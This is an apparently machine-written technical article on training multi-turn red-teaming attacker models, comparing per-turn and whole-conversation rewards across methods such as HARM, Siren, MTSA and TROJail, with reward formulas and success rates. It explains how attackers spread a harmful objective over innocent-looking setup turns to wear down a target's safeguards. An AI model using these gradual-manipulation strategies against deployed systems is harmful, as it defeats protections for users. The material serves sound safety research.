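# Short-horizon and long-horizon training of multi-turn red-teaming agents

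## How an attacker is trained to hold a conversation

Red teaming a language model means attacking it to find its failures before a malicious user does. People used to do most of this by hand, typing messages into a chatbot and noting which ones got a reply that its developer had trained it not to give. Developers now also train other language models to do this. The trained model, called the attacker, sends a message to the model being tested, called the target. The target replies, and a judge (another model or a simple rule) scores how far the reply counts as a failure. An attacker message and its reply make up one turn, and a multi-turn attacker continues the conversation for several turns.

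Short-horizon, or myopic, training rewards each of the attacker's messages only for the immediate reply. Long-horizon training also rewards a message for what happens in later turns. The difference matters for setup turns, which achieve nothing by themselves but make a later failure more likely.

### Why developers train attackers

According to *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), fixed collections of attacks are small, so a model trained on them soon resists the patterns they contain but stays vulnerable to an adversary who changes tactics. The paper describes GPT-Red, an attacker trained by OpenAI. An attacker that keeps training can supply new attacks when the old ones stop working. OpenAI has used GPT-Red or one of its precursors in training every production model since GPT-5.2, and it also uses GPT-Red for evaluation. On scenarios from a 2025 competition in prompt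 injection (planting instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page), GPT-Red found more working attacks than human red-teamers. It usually alters one file or one search result rather than holding a conversation, and it builds up an attack over several turns only in some training settings.

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft found that a model that refuses nothing does not automatically make a good attacker, so it may still need training. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *MJ*, object to using very large commercial models instead, because they are expensive and results obtained with them are hard to reproduce. Their own attacker has only about four billion parameters and, once trained, can run against target after target.

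### What a single message misses

In a multi-turn attack, every message can look harmless. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain in *MT-JailBench* that the attacker spreads the objective over the conversation. Early turns establish an innocent context and a cooperative tone, and the real request becomes clear only once the target has accepted part of the framing. Many safeguards work best when the harmful intent is explicit and contained in one message. A gradual manipulation failure occurs when the cumulative effect of the conversation leads the target to a failure it would not show if asked directly.

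*TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) measured how often models give unsafe medical guidance after a safe first reply, without using a trained attacker. In each of its 500 scenarios, a user describes a serious illness, announces a plan to treat it without a doctor, asks for medication advice and then sends two follow-up questions. Eight models were tested on every scenario, for a total of 4,000 conversations. The models gave unsafe guidance in 26.4% of first replies, 63.0% of second replies and 53.1% of third replies. Of the 2,915 conversations with a fully safe first reply, 61.4% contained unsafe guidance later, and the rate for individual models ranged from 24.4% to 96.2%.

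A test that stopped after one message would have passed all 2,915. But the follow-up questions also reworded the request, so the design cannot separate the effect of the accumulated conversation from the effect of the wording. These are gradual failures in the strict sense only if the accumulated conversation caused them. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) reports a related pattern in health conversations, where models drift from their initial stance as the user keeps raising alternatives.

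Single-message scores can also mislead people choosing between models. In *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), scores on isolated requests and on conversations correlate fairly well (rank correlation 0.73), but the model ranked sixth on isolated requests ranks first in conversation, and another falls from third to eighth.

### Once round the training loop

In a harmless example, a grocer's chatbot has instructions never to use the word "pineapple", and the test goal is a reply that contains it. The judge gives 0 for an ordinary reply, 0.5 for one that plainly describes the fruit without naming it, and 1 for one that uses the word.

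The training program gives the attacker a goal, and the attacker writes a first message. The target replies, and the judge scores the reply. The program adds the message and reply to the conversation history, which the attacker uses to write its next message. This repeats until the last turn, and the full sequence of turns is called a trajectory. The program runs the whole conversation several times for the same goal, and the attempts differ because the attacker samples its words with some randomness. The program then updates the attacker, changing its weights to make the better-scoring messages more probable. The next round starts with the updated attacker.

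Park and colleagues score every turn and update the attacker once, after collecting all the attempts. The slowest part of their training is generating conversations with the target, which takes about 88 of the 149 seconds in an average step. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a similar cycle and keeps scoring separate, so the judge can be a language model, a fixed rule or a small classifier.

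The training loop of goal, attack, reply and reward is older than multi-turn training. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) already used it. "Multi-step" in the title refers to a series of separate attacks, not the turns of one conversation, and the attacker is rewarded both for succeeding and for differing from its earlier attempts.

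Attackers also differ in whether they see the replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues use a closed loop, in which the attacker reads each reply before writing its next message. They contrast this with SEMA, an earlier attacker that writes all its messages in advance. An attacker like SEMA can plan setup turns but cannot change course after a refusal.

### States, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning, or learning from scores by trial and error, has a fixed vocabulary for this loop. The state is everything the attacker has in front of it when it writes: the goal and, after the first turn, the conversation so far. The action is the whole next message. The policy is the attacker itself, seen as a rule that gives each possible message a probability in each state. The reward $r_t$ is the number that turn $t$ earns. In the work of Park and colleagues it is the judge's score for the reply, on a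 scale from −1 to 1, with −1 for turns on which the attacker refuses to write the message at all. (Attackers usually start out as ordinary safety-trained models, so this does happen.)

The return adds up the rewards from a given turn to the end of the conversation:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T$$

Here $T$ is the last turn, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Equivalently, $R_t = r_t + \gamma R_{t+1}$. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return from the first turn.

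If a three-turn conversation with the grocer's chatbot scores 0, 0 and 1, the return from the first message is 1 when $\gamma = 1$, 0.25 when $\gamma = 0.5$, and 0 when $\gamma = 0$. Park and colleagues set $\gamma = 1$. This return counts every turn, so with $\gamma = 1$ a conversation that scores 0, 1 and 1 has a return of 2, and the attacker gains by succeeding early and then keeping the target in a failing state. An outcome reward gives the whole trajectory one score, usually based on the final reply, so it would treat the two conversations as equal.

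"Horizon" can mean the number of turns a conversation may last, or the number of later turns that count towards the reward for a message. An attacker can hold five-turn conversations even if its training was purely myopic, meaning that no later turns counted towards the reward. Conversation length also varies between papers. In *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025), a conversation ends at the first success or at a turn limit, while Park and colleagues always run five turns.

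### From scores to a better attacker

Work on multi-turn attackers mainly uses rejection sampling, preference optimization and GRPO to update the attacker's weights based on the scores.

Rejection sampling is the simplest method. The program generates several attempts, keeps those with the best scores and trains the attacker to imitate them. If one of four conversations with the grocer's chatbot succeeds, the attacker trains on that one and discards the other three. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats rejection sampling as a basic technique of the field.

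Preference optimization uses the failures too. Its best-known form, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), takes pairs of attempts at the same task, a better one $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$, and minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $x$ is the state, $\pi$ the attacker in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen earlier copy, $\sigma$ the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ a setting for how closely the attacker must stay to the copy. In words, the better attempt should gain probability relative to the worse one. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) explains why this can replace reinforcement learning proper. The best policy for a given reward has a known form, except for one normalizing term that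 nobody can compute in practice. That term is the same for both attempts, so it drops out when one subtracts one from the other.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) works with a whole group of attempts at the same goal. Each attempt gets an advantage, a measure of how much better it did than the group's average:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. If four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update makes the words of the successful attempt more probable and those of the failures less probable. A cap limits how much any one update can gain from changing a word's probability. Older methods such as PPO need a second network to estimate how promising each state is, whereas GRPO gets its baseline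 from the group. However, a group with identical scores provides no training signal, which can happen when every attempt against a strong target fails. Bullwinkel and colleagues set the advantage to zero when scores are identical. GRPO was also first developed for single answers, each with one score, and its formula does not specify how to divide a score among the turns of a conversation.

Evidence from outside red teaming is mixed on whether the choice of update method matters. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found rejection sampling competitive with GRPO on reasoning tasks, and traced GRPO's advantage mainly to its ignoring prompts on which every answer was wrong. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared the two methods on a counting task with the same prompts and checker, and GRPO scored 8.4 to 10.9 percentage points higher. That result comes from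 one synthetic task and one small model, but a gap that large could confuse comparisons between attackers. SEMA uses GRPO, while two other multi-turn attackers, Siren and MTSA, use DPO. When attackers differ in both update method and reward horizon, we can't tell from their results alone which of the two caused a difference.

### Counting successes

The usual measure of an attacker is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of test goals on which it succeeds. ASR@k allows k separate conversations per goal and counts the goal as a success if any of them works:

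$$\text{ASR@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{g=1}^{N} \max_{1 \le i \le k} S_{g,i}$$

with $N$ goals, and $S_{g,i} = 1$ if conversation $i$ on goal $g$ succeeded and 0 if not. That leaves open what success in a conversation means. It can mean a failure at any turn, or a failure in the last reply.

The attack success rate (ASR) depends heavily on how success is measured. Park and colleagues trained an attacker against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and tested it on the same model. Its ASR was 87.82% with one conversation per goal and success counted at any of five turns, and 96.84% with three conversations per goal. When only the last reply counted, one conversation per goal gave 71.42%. That figure may come from a separate training run, so the gap of 16 points is approximate. No formula converts one measure into another. If all goals were equally hard, a rate of 87.82% for one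 conversation would imply about 99.8% for three independent ones. The measured rate is lower, as one would expect when failures cluster on a few hard goals.

A developer who wants to know whether the target ever produced something harmful would naturally count success at any turn, since a later refusal does not undo an earlier answer. Of the 2,521 medical conversations in Jamil and Schmitt that were unsafe at the second turn, 495 were safe again at the third. Kasu, Lukas and Poppi (2026), in *When the Chain of Thought Knows Better*, warn that a model can settle into an unsafe stance early in a long dialogue and still have the same final-turn refusal rate as a robust model. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) reports both any-turn and final-turn failure, which is the safest practice. Both counts also depend on the judge and on how many attempts the attacker gets.

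### Three meanings of "greedy"

Discussions of short-horizon attackers often use the word "greedy", and it can refer to three different choices.

One approach works at test time, when the program has the attacker write several candidate messages and sends the one with the best score. This is short-sighted if the score measures only the immediate reply, because messages that set up later turns are passed over. If the score is a good estimate of how the conversation will end, picking the top candidate also suits the long run.

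Another is rewarding each turn separately in training, which is myopic training as defined above. This shapes the attacker's weights, so its effect remains no matter how one selects messages afterwards.

The discount factor $\gamma$ determines how much a later success counts. A success four turns later keeps about 66% of its value with $\gamma = 0.9$ and about 6% with $\gamma = 0.5$. Discounting amounts to myopic training only when $\gamma = 0$.

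The reverse does not hold, so checking only a paper's $\gamma$ can mislead a reader. Park and colleagues give later turns a separate weight, $\alpha$, in the advantage of each message. In one of their experiments, $\alpha$ is 0 while $\gamma$ stays at 1, which makes the training fully myopic.

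## Rewarding each turn by its immediate result

Myopic training treats a conversation as a series of one-message problems. At each turn, the attacker writes several candidate messages for the same conversation history. The target replies to each one, the judge scores the replies, and the training program ranks the candidates by score. The attacker then trains on this ranking through rejection sampling or DPO. The program adds one candidate and its reply to the history and repeats the process for the next turn. In *TROJail*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2025) describe earlier multi-turn attackers in roughly these terms and criticize them as short-sighted.

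Rewarding each turn by its immediate result gives every message a score at once, even in a conversation that eventually fails. All the candidates at a turn answer the same history, so a high score can't come from a lucky start to the conversation. The method also doesn't have to use more target calls. Four candidates at each of five turns take 20 calls, the same as four complete five-turn conversations.

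### A two-turn example

Suppose a shop's chatbot has instructions not to give discounts, and the attacker's goal is to make it offer one within two turns. The attacker can open by asking for a discount outright. The chatbot hedges, which the judge scores at 0.3, and then becomes more guarded, so the second turn scores only 0.2. The attacker can instead open by asking what the shop does when a competitor sells the same kettle for less. The chatbot describes its policy, which scores 0 because it hasn't offered a discount. When the attacker then asks it to apply the policy, the reply scores 0.7.

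With discount factor $\gamma$, the direct request has a return of $0.3 + 0.2\gamma$ and the preparatory question has a return of $0.7\gamma$. The preparatory question has the higher return when $0.7\gamma > 0.3 + 0.2\gamma$, or $\gamma > 0.6$.

| $\gamma$ | Direct request | Preparatory question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Myopic training corresponds to the first row, so it makes the direct request more likely. The effect also reinforces itself, because as the attacker asks the preparatory question less often, it gets fewer chances to practise the follow-up that makes the question worthwhile.

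The 0.7 depends on that follow-up. An untrained attacker might ask the preparatory question, follow it up poorly and score only 0.25 on the second turn. Its return would then be 0.25 even with $\gamma = 1$, compared with 0.50 for the direct request. The preparatory question gives a higher return only if the second turn scores above 0.5. Counting later turns makes it possible for training to find setup turns, but an attacker that can't yet exploit them may still learn to avoid them.

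### Keeping the message with the worst reply

HARM is the clearest early case of myopic training. In *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) started from Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small chat model from Meta, and first trained it to imitate human red-teamers. They used a dataset from Anthropic of 38,961 conversations in which people attacked various models. The model learned to write the human's messages instead of the assistant's replies, which a chatbot would normally learn.

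The second stage used rewards. At each turn the attacker wrote several messages, the target answered them all, and a separate model scored the safety of each answer. The program kept the message that drew the least safe answer. The attacker then trained on the kept messages, mixed with the human conversations. This method was chosen because reinforcement learning with PPO took too long when every update needed fresh multi-turn conversations.

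Zhang and colleagues measured success by the flipping rate, the share of conversations in which the safety score falls by at least a set threshold from one turn to the next. The second stage raised this rate against all three targets (Vicuna-7B, Beaver-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat), with larger gains for targets that had flipped less often before. In a smaller test with 100 opening questions, GPT-3.5-turbo, given only written instructions for acting as an attacker, scored between the two versions of HARM.

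Choosing messages by their immediate replies therefore improved on imitating people. The comparison included no attacker trained with a longer horizon, so it is unknown whether one would have done better still. The flipping rate is also poorly suited to answering that question, because it can miss the slow decline one would expect from gradual manipulation. With a threshold of 6 points, a target whose safety score drops by 3 points on each of three successive turns loses 9 points without flipping once. Both stages of training used human conversations, so any setup turns that HARM uses may come from the people it imitated.

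The same work also retrained a target, Zephyr-7B, on 3,808 of its own failures on single questions, paired with safer answers. The multi-turn attacker flipped the retrained model much less often, but the share of harmless questions the model refused rose from 2.8% to 16.0%. HARM's multi-turn attacker helped measure the effect of the retraining but supplied none of the training data.

### Two attackers that look further than their reputation

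Neither Siren nor MTSA fits well among methods that optimize each turn independently, though Xiong and colleagues group both there with HARM.

Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *Siren*, collected conversations with GPT-4o and labelled each reply as harmful or harmless, which is turn-level feedback. But when a reply was labelled harmful, they kept all the attacker's messages up to that point for training, whatever the labels on the earlier replies. This rule would keep the preparatory question from a successful conversation with the shop's chatbot, whereas a strictly myopic rule would discard it. The drawback is that Siren's rule also keeps early messages that contributed nothing.

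After learning to imitate these conversations, the attacker was trained with DPO. The preferred message in each pair came from the collected data, and the rejected one came from Baichuan-13B, a weaker model whose output was often badly formatted or not in English. Such pairs teach an attacker to write competent messages, but teach it little about which of two competent messages will draw the more harmful reply, either immediately or later in the conversation.

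With attackers of seven to eight billion parameters, Siren reached an attack success rate of 70% against GPT-4o and 90% against Gemini 1.5 Pro, but at most 32% against Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a test on 50 goals against Mistral-7B, the full procedure succeeded on 86%, imitation alone on 68% and DPO alone on 52%. The judge received the target's reply without the test goal, so a harmful but irrelevant reply could count as a success. The same base attacker scored 34% against GPT-4o after training on one style of conversation and 66% after training on another. Because changing the training data alone made a difference of 32 points, it is hard to credit Siren's results to its reward scheme.

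MTSA is further still from myopic training. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MTSA*, trained an attacker and a target in alternation, using what they call future rewards. The program takes a turn from a finished conversation and generates an alternative to the message at that turn. It then plays both versions on to the last turn and scores how each one ends. In symbols,

$$Q(s_h, y_h) \approx R(s_{H+1})$$

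where $Q(s_h, y_h)$ is the reward to expect after sending message $y_h$ in state $s_h$ at turn $h$, and $R(s_{H+1})$ is the score of the state in which that particular conversation ended. For the attacker, this score combines how unsafe the target's output was with how varied the attacks were. The message with the better ending becomes the preferred one in a DPO pair. In the shop example, the preparatory question would beat the direct request by 0.7 to 0.2 (leaving variety aside), even though it scores nothing on its own turn.

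Later papers disagree about how to classify this:

- Xiong and colleagues call MTSA's optimization greedy and turn-level.
- He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Turns Matter*, describe it in their introduction as maximizing immediate harmfulness, and in an appendix as using future rewards.
- Park and colleagues list it as "indirect future-aware credit", but their text connects the future reward with training the target.

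Guo and colleagues' formula for the attacker ranks its messages by "the rewards of their ending states", so the attacker is trained on future rewards. The confusion is understandable because they present future rewards mainly as a way to make the target more robust. The program uses immediate scores only to choose which turns to rewrite, picking those with less harmful replies. It is likely to pick a good setup turn, but it keeps that turn if it leads to a better ending than the alternative does.

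A single ending is a noisy estimate, though. Suppose one message leads to success 60% of the time and the alternative 40%. If the program continues the conversation once from each message, both will succeed or both will fail 48% of the time, only the better message will succeed 36% of the time, and only the worse one 16%. Nearly a third of the pairs with different endings would then train the agent to prefer the worse message.

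MTSA's average success rate over six targets rose from 58.1% after the first round of training to 61.1% after the second and 63.9% after the third. The strongest rival method in the comparison reached 53.4%. The targets also became harder to attack. The final attacker succeeded on 74.5% of goals against the original Zephyr-7B and 23.5% against the trained version; for Llama-2-7B-Chat, the figures were 50.5% and 24.0%. Guo and colleagues compared future rewards with ordinary DPO and two other training methods only for the target, so we don't know how much future rewards contributed to the attacker's success. On a five-point scale, average harmfulness peaked at 3.49 in the third turn and fell to 2.84 by the fifth.

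Playing conversations on to the end costs extra. For training the target, the bill came to 2,158 tokens, against 1,792 for training on the last turn alone. That is about 20% more. (The paper gives 17%, which is the difference divided by the larger figure.)

### Scoring every turn inside GRPO

By 2026, researchers could train multi-turn attackers by rewarding the outcome of a whole conversation. Bullwinkel and colleagues still scored each turn separately, which they defend as "proper credit assignment". They argue that a message should earn a high reward if it obtains compliance and almost none if it triggers a refusal, however the conversation ends.

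If the target refuses a clumsy message and a later one works, a single score for the whole conversation rewards both. Scoring each turn by its immediate result fixes this by rewarding only the message that worked. But it also gives almost no reward to a message that prepared the success, so a setup turn scores about the same as a dead end.

The comparison group adds to the difficulty. It contains every turn of every conversation about the same goal. Take one conversation with the shop's chatbot that opens with the direct request (scores 0.3 and 0.2) and one that opens with the preparatory question (0 and 0.7). The four scores average 0.3 and have a standard deviation of about 0.25, which gives these advantages:

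| Message | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 0.3 | 0 |
| Its follow-up | 0.2 | −0.39 |
| Preparatory question | 0 | −1.18 |
| Its follow-up | 0.7 | +1.57 |

The update makes the winning follow-up more probable and the question that led to it less probable. The question would still become less probable if first turns were compared only with other first turns, since 0 is less than 0.3. Pooling adds a further bias if replies tend to score higher late in a conversation, because opening messages then get negative advantages on average, whatever their quality.

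Two features of the method soften this. The judge multiplies a reply's relevance to the goal by the sum of its harmfulness and its level of detail, so a relevant and detailed reply with nothing harmful in it can still earn up to half of the maximum. A second reward rates the attacker's messages as a series, including how well they progress from turn to turn, so some messages that prepare for later turns can also earn credit. But this second reward depends on how the messages read, not on what the target later did.

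Training produced strong attackers against GPT-4.1, the main target. GPT-4.1 also served as the judge during training, but a separate classifier counted successes in the tests. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful test goals, an attacker based on Qwen2.5-14B succeeded on 91.0%, up from 60.0% with the same instructions and no training. A seven-billion-parameter version went from 37.0% to 84.5%. The larger model reached 79.5% when it trained and attacked with single messages. Its multi-turn result is 11.5 points higher, but this is weak evidence that setup turns help, because a five-turn conversation also gives the attacker up to five chances.

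Bullwinkel and colleagues also compared their attacker with SEMA, which trains on the score of the final turn. Against three targets not used in its training, their attacker succeeded on 82.0% to 88.5% of HarmBench goals, compared with 71.5% to 79.5% for a SEMA attacker built on the same base model. On AdvBench, which supplied the training goals for both methods, SEMA did better against two of the three targets. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that their advantage on unfamiliar goals comes from adapting to the target's replies, which SEMA cannot do, so the comparison does not show that the short horizon is better. Their attacker also trained on conversations of at most three turns, starting from a version that had already learned to succeed with one message, which left little room or need for slow preparation.

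Next, the Microsoft team trained a defender, Qwen2.5-7B, in alternation with an attacker. Attack success on HarmBench fell from 18.8% to 8.1% when the defender trained against a 7-billion-parameter attacker, and to 4.7% against a 14-billion-parameter one. On WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, it fell from 85.9% to 31.7% with the smaller attacker and 21.2% with the larger. An earlier method, AdvGame, reduced attack success on WildJailbreak to 8.5%. The team suspects that their attacker's narrow range of approaches left the defender less prepared for unfamiliar attacks.

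The defender trained against the larger attacker hardly changed in general ability, scoring 73.3% on the knowledge test MMLU, compared with 73.5% before. On one of two tests of its willingness to answer harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, its score fell from 99.2% to 88.8%. These defenders trained only against single-message attackers, so their results can't show whether per-turn rewards in a conversation produce an attacker that is useful for training defenders.

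### When the best immediate message is also the best overall

A message $a$ in state $s$ is worth

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma V(s_a)$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the expected immediate score, $s_a$ is the state after the target's reply, and $V(s_a)$ is the return the attacker can expect from there (averaged over possible replies). Myopic choice looks only at $r$. If $a$ has the higher immediate score, choosing it over $b$ is right as long as

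$$r(s,a) - r(s,b) \ge \gamma\left[V(s_b) - V(s_a)\right]$$

The immediate gain must be at least as large as the discounted loss of expected later reward. In the shop example, this means $0.3 \ge 0.5\gamma$, so $\gamma$ can be at most 0.6, as before.

The inequality always holds if turns do not affect each other, because $V$ is then the same after every message and the right-hand side is zero. This is true of the last turn in any conversation, and of a target that treats each message as if it were the first. Maximizing each turn's chance of success also works if the tester counts success at any turn. With independent turns, the chance of at least one success is $1 - \prod_t (1 - p_t)$, where $p_t$ is the chance of success at turn $t$, and this increases with each $p_t$. If turns do affect each other, but the choice of message can change the later return by at most $\Delta$, a myopic choice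 at that turn loses at most $\gamma\Delta$.

Real targets do not generally behave this way. He et al. took successful conversations, deleted one earlier turn at a time and had the target answer the final message again. The new reply was safe in 47.1% of cases. Some of this may be chance, since a target can answer the same conversation differently, but the figure is high enough that independence is a poor default assumption.

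How much the turns depend on each other also varies by target. He and colleagues found that attacks could recover from a refusal in the first two turns against Qwen2.5-7B, but rarely did against gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. A premature direct request does little harm against Qwen2.5-7B but can make the whole attack fail against gpt-oss-20b, so the same myopic attacker might be nearly optimal against one model and poor against another.

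Choosing each message by its immediate score is also optimal if the score reflects future prospects well enough to rank messages in the same order as $Q$, even if it doesn't predict the final result accurately. Ordinary harmfulness scores seem to do this badly. In successful conversations that Xiong and colleagues examined, the score showed little progress before jumping at the last turn. Some of that jump is expected because their conversations stop at the first success, but the scores could still have risen gradually before then. The similarity in meaning between the replies and the test goal rose steadily.

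Zhang and colleagues tested HARM on six targets, and for four of them the average safety score fell with every turn. This doesn't necessarily mean that the score tracked gradual progress within each conversation, because an average over many conversations can fall smoothly even when the score in each one drops suddenly, as long as the drops come at different turns.

A judge that gives partial credit can bring the two orders closer. If the shop chatbot's explanation of its pricing policy earned 0.4 for being relevant and detailed, the preparatory question would score higher immediately than the direct request, and the agent would learn to ask it under myopic training. But an equally relevant explanation that didn't help the attack succeed later would also earn 0.4, so partial credit helps only to the extent that relevance predicts later success.

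## Rewarding the outcome of the whole conversation

Trajectory-level training plays several complete conversations about the same goal and gives each conversation one score. TROJail, which Xiong and colleagues first posted as RL-MTJail and published at the ACL conference in July 2026, takes that score from the last reply:

$$r_o(\tau_i) = r(x_0, y_i^{\text{last}})$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the $i$-th conversation, $x_0$ is the test goal, $y_i^{\text{last}}$ is the target's final reply and $r$ is the judge's score. GRPO then compares the conversation with the others in its group, and every message in it receives the same advantage:

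$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{r_o(\tau_i) - \mu}{\sigma} \quad \text{for every turn } t$$

With scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0, as in the earlier example, every message in the successful conversation gets an advantage of about 1.73, and every message in the failed ones gets about −0.58. In the shop example, the conversation that opens with the preparatory question ends at 0.7, and the one that opens with the direct request ends at 0.2. If the group contains only these two conversations, every message in the first gets an advantage of +1 and every message in the second gets −1. The preparatory question therefore gets the same advantage as the follow-up that got the discount, whereas pooled per-turn scoring gave it −1.18.

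The same rule also rewards a pointless message in a successful conversation and punishes a good setup turn if the attacker fails to build on it. These errors average out, but slowly. Suppose one opening leads to success 40% of the time and another 20%, and the attacker uses them equally often. In a large group, a success has an advantage of about 1.53 and a failure about −0.65. The better opening averages +0.22 and the worse one −0.22, so training favors the better opening on average. But it takes about 40 conversations with each opening before the gap between their averages exceeds twice its standard error.

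In Xiong and colleagues' method, a conversation ends as soon as a reply passes the judge's threshold, so scoring the last reply amounts to counting success at any turn. The training objective also averages over the turns of each conversation, so a message in a two-turn success gets two and a half times the weight of a message in a five-turn success. This slightly favours quicker successes, even though the reward has no discount factor.

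### Earlier adversaries for robots and games

Researchers compared learned adversaries with step-by-step attacks before anyone trained attackers for chatbots. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied an adversary that slightly falsifies what an agent observes at each step, without changing the world. If the agent is fixed, the adversary can treat the agent and its surroundings as a single environment, and its reward is the negative of the agent's. Finding the strongest adversary is then an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The adversary needs no access to the agent's internals, just as a red-teaming attacker needs only the target's replies.

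In a small grid world, the adversary repeatedly sent the agent into a trap by shifting the agent's perceived position by just one cell. On two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, a strong earlier attack made the agent stop moving, which cut its reward to less than a tenth of normal. The learned adversary made the agent run in the wrong direction, which made its reward strongly negative. The two attacks also compute their disturbances differently, so the longer horizon may not explain the whole gap. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) introduced another learned adversary, PA-AD, which beat earlier attacks in Atari games and on simulated robots.

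These results favour planning ahead, but they come from an easier setting. A simulated robot earns or loses reward at every step, so its adversary gets constant feedback, whereas an attacker in a conversation may get none until the last turn.

### When every attempt fails

If a conversation succeeds with probability $p$, and the judge gives only 0 or 1, a group of $G$ attempts provides a training signal with probability

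$$1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$$

The last term covers groups in which every attempt succeeds, which are just as uninformative. At a 2% success rate, all ten attempts in a group fail $0.98^{10} \approx 82\%$ of the time, and the attacker learns nothing from them. With five turns per conversation, a group requires 50 target calls, so the program makes about 270 calls for each group that contains a success. Larger groups are less likely to fail entirely (about half do with 35 attempts), but still only one in 50 conversations succeeds.

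Success rates this low are natural for strategies that need preparation. An attacker that makes the right choice one time in four, and needs three right choices in a row, succeeds 1.6% of the time. When a group of ten conversations contains a single success, that conversation's advantage is 3.0, and the update strongly reinforces all of the attacker's messages in it, including any that did not contribute to the success.

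A judge that gives graded scores avoids groups with no training signal, but it can make the attacker learn from meaningless differences in score. Four failures that score 0.03, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have the same advantages as four conversations that score 1, 0, 0 and 0, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. TROJail's judge gives graded scores, so the attacker also learns from groups in which every attack failed, whether or not the small differences are meaningful.

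Training against an easier target is another way to get more reward, but the resulting attacker seems to work less well on other targets. Xiong and colleagues trained separate attackers against four small open models and tested each attacker on all four. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the attacker trained on Gemma-2-9B, one of the harder targets, succeeded on 66.3% of goals (averaged over three benchmarks), while the one trained on Mistral-7B, the easiest, succeeded on 42.2%.

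### What TROJail adds to the outcome

Xiong and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter attacker with the outcome reward alone. It reached an average ASR@3 of 81.4%, compared with 67.3% for MTSA and 47.1% for Siren. They conclude that optimizing whole trajectories is fundamentally more effective than optimizing turns. The comparison doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because MTSA and Siren also use DPO instead of GRPO, and MTSA already ranks messages by how the conversation ends.

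TROJail then adds two process rewards to every turn. The refusal term is

$$r_{h_1}(x_t) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the target refuses} \\ r(x_0, y_t) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $x_t$ is the attacker's message and $y_t$ the reply. Its purpose is to discourage messages so blunt that they trigger a refusal and spoil the rest of the conversation, a pattern that the team had seen when inserting messages into existing conversations. The relevance term is

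$$r_{h_2}(x_t) = \frac{t}{|\tau|}\cos\big(e(x_0), e(y_t)\big)$$

where $|\tau|$ is the number of turns and $e$ converts a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine is high when the reply is close in meaning to the test goal, and the factor $t/|\tau|$ makes closeness count for more later on.

The program adds the two terms to get $r_h$, standardizes the result over all turns in the group, and sums it from the current turn to the end:

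$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \hat{A}^{\,o}_i + \lambda \sum_{s=t}^{|\tau_i|} \frac{r_h(x_{i,s}) - \mu_h}{\sigma_h}$$

$\hat{A}^{\,o}_i$ is the outcome advantage from before, and $\lambda$ is 0.1, so the outcome normally dominates.

In an ablation (a test that removes parts of a method) against Gemma-2-9B, the outcome reward alone gave an average ASR@3 of 65.4%. Adding the relevance term raised it to 70.4%, adding the refusal term raised it to 75.5%, and adding both raised it to 77.8%. The joint gain of 12.4 points is smaller than the sum of the separate gains, 15.1 points, so the effects of the two terms partly overlap.

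Gemma-2-9B is also the target where process rewards helped most. The table averages the results over the three benchmarks. Its middle column shows a rival method, which trains a separate model to infer process rewards from outcomes.

| Target | Outcome only | Inferred process rewards | TROJail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.2 | 71.1 | 80.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.1 | 93.1 | 92.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 65.4 | 76.8 | 77.8 |
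| Mistral-7B | 89.0 | 93.7 | 94.3 |
| Average | 81.4 | 83.7 | 86.2 |

TROJail's two terms made almost no difference against Qwen2.5-7B and little against Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen2.5-7B left hardly any room to improve, but Llama-3.1-8B was a hard target and the terms still helped little, so scarcity of reward can't be the only factor in whether process rewards help. With the inferred rewards, the attacker did eight points worse against Llama-3.1-8B. The gain against Gemma-2-9B is therefore not a reliable guide for choosing an objective for a new target.

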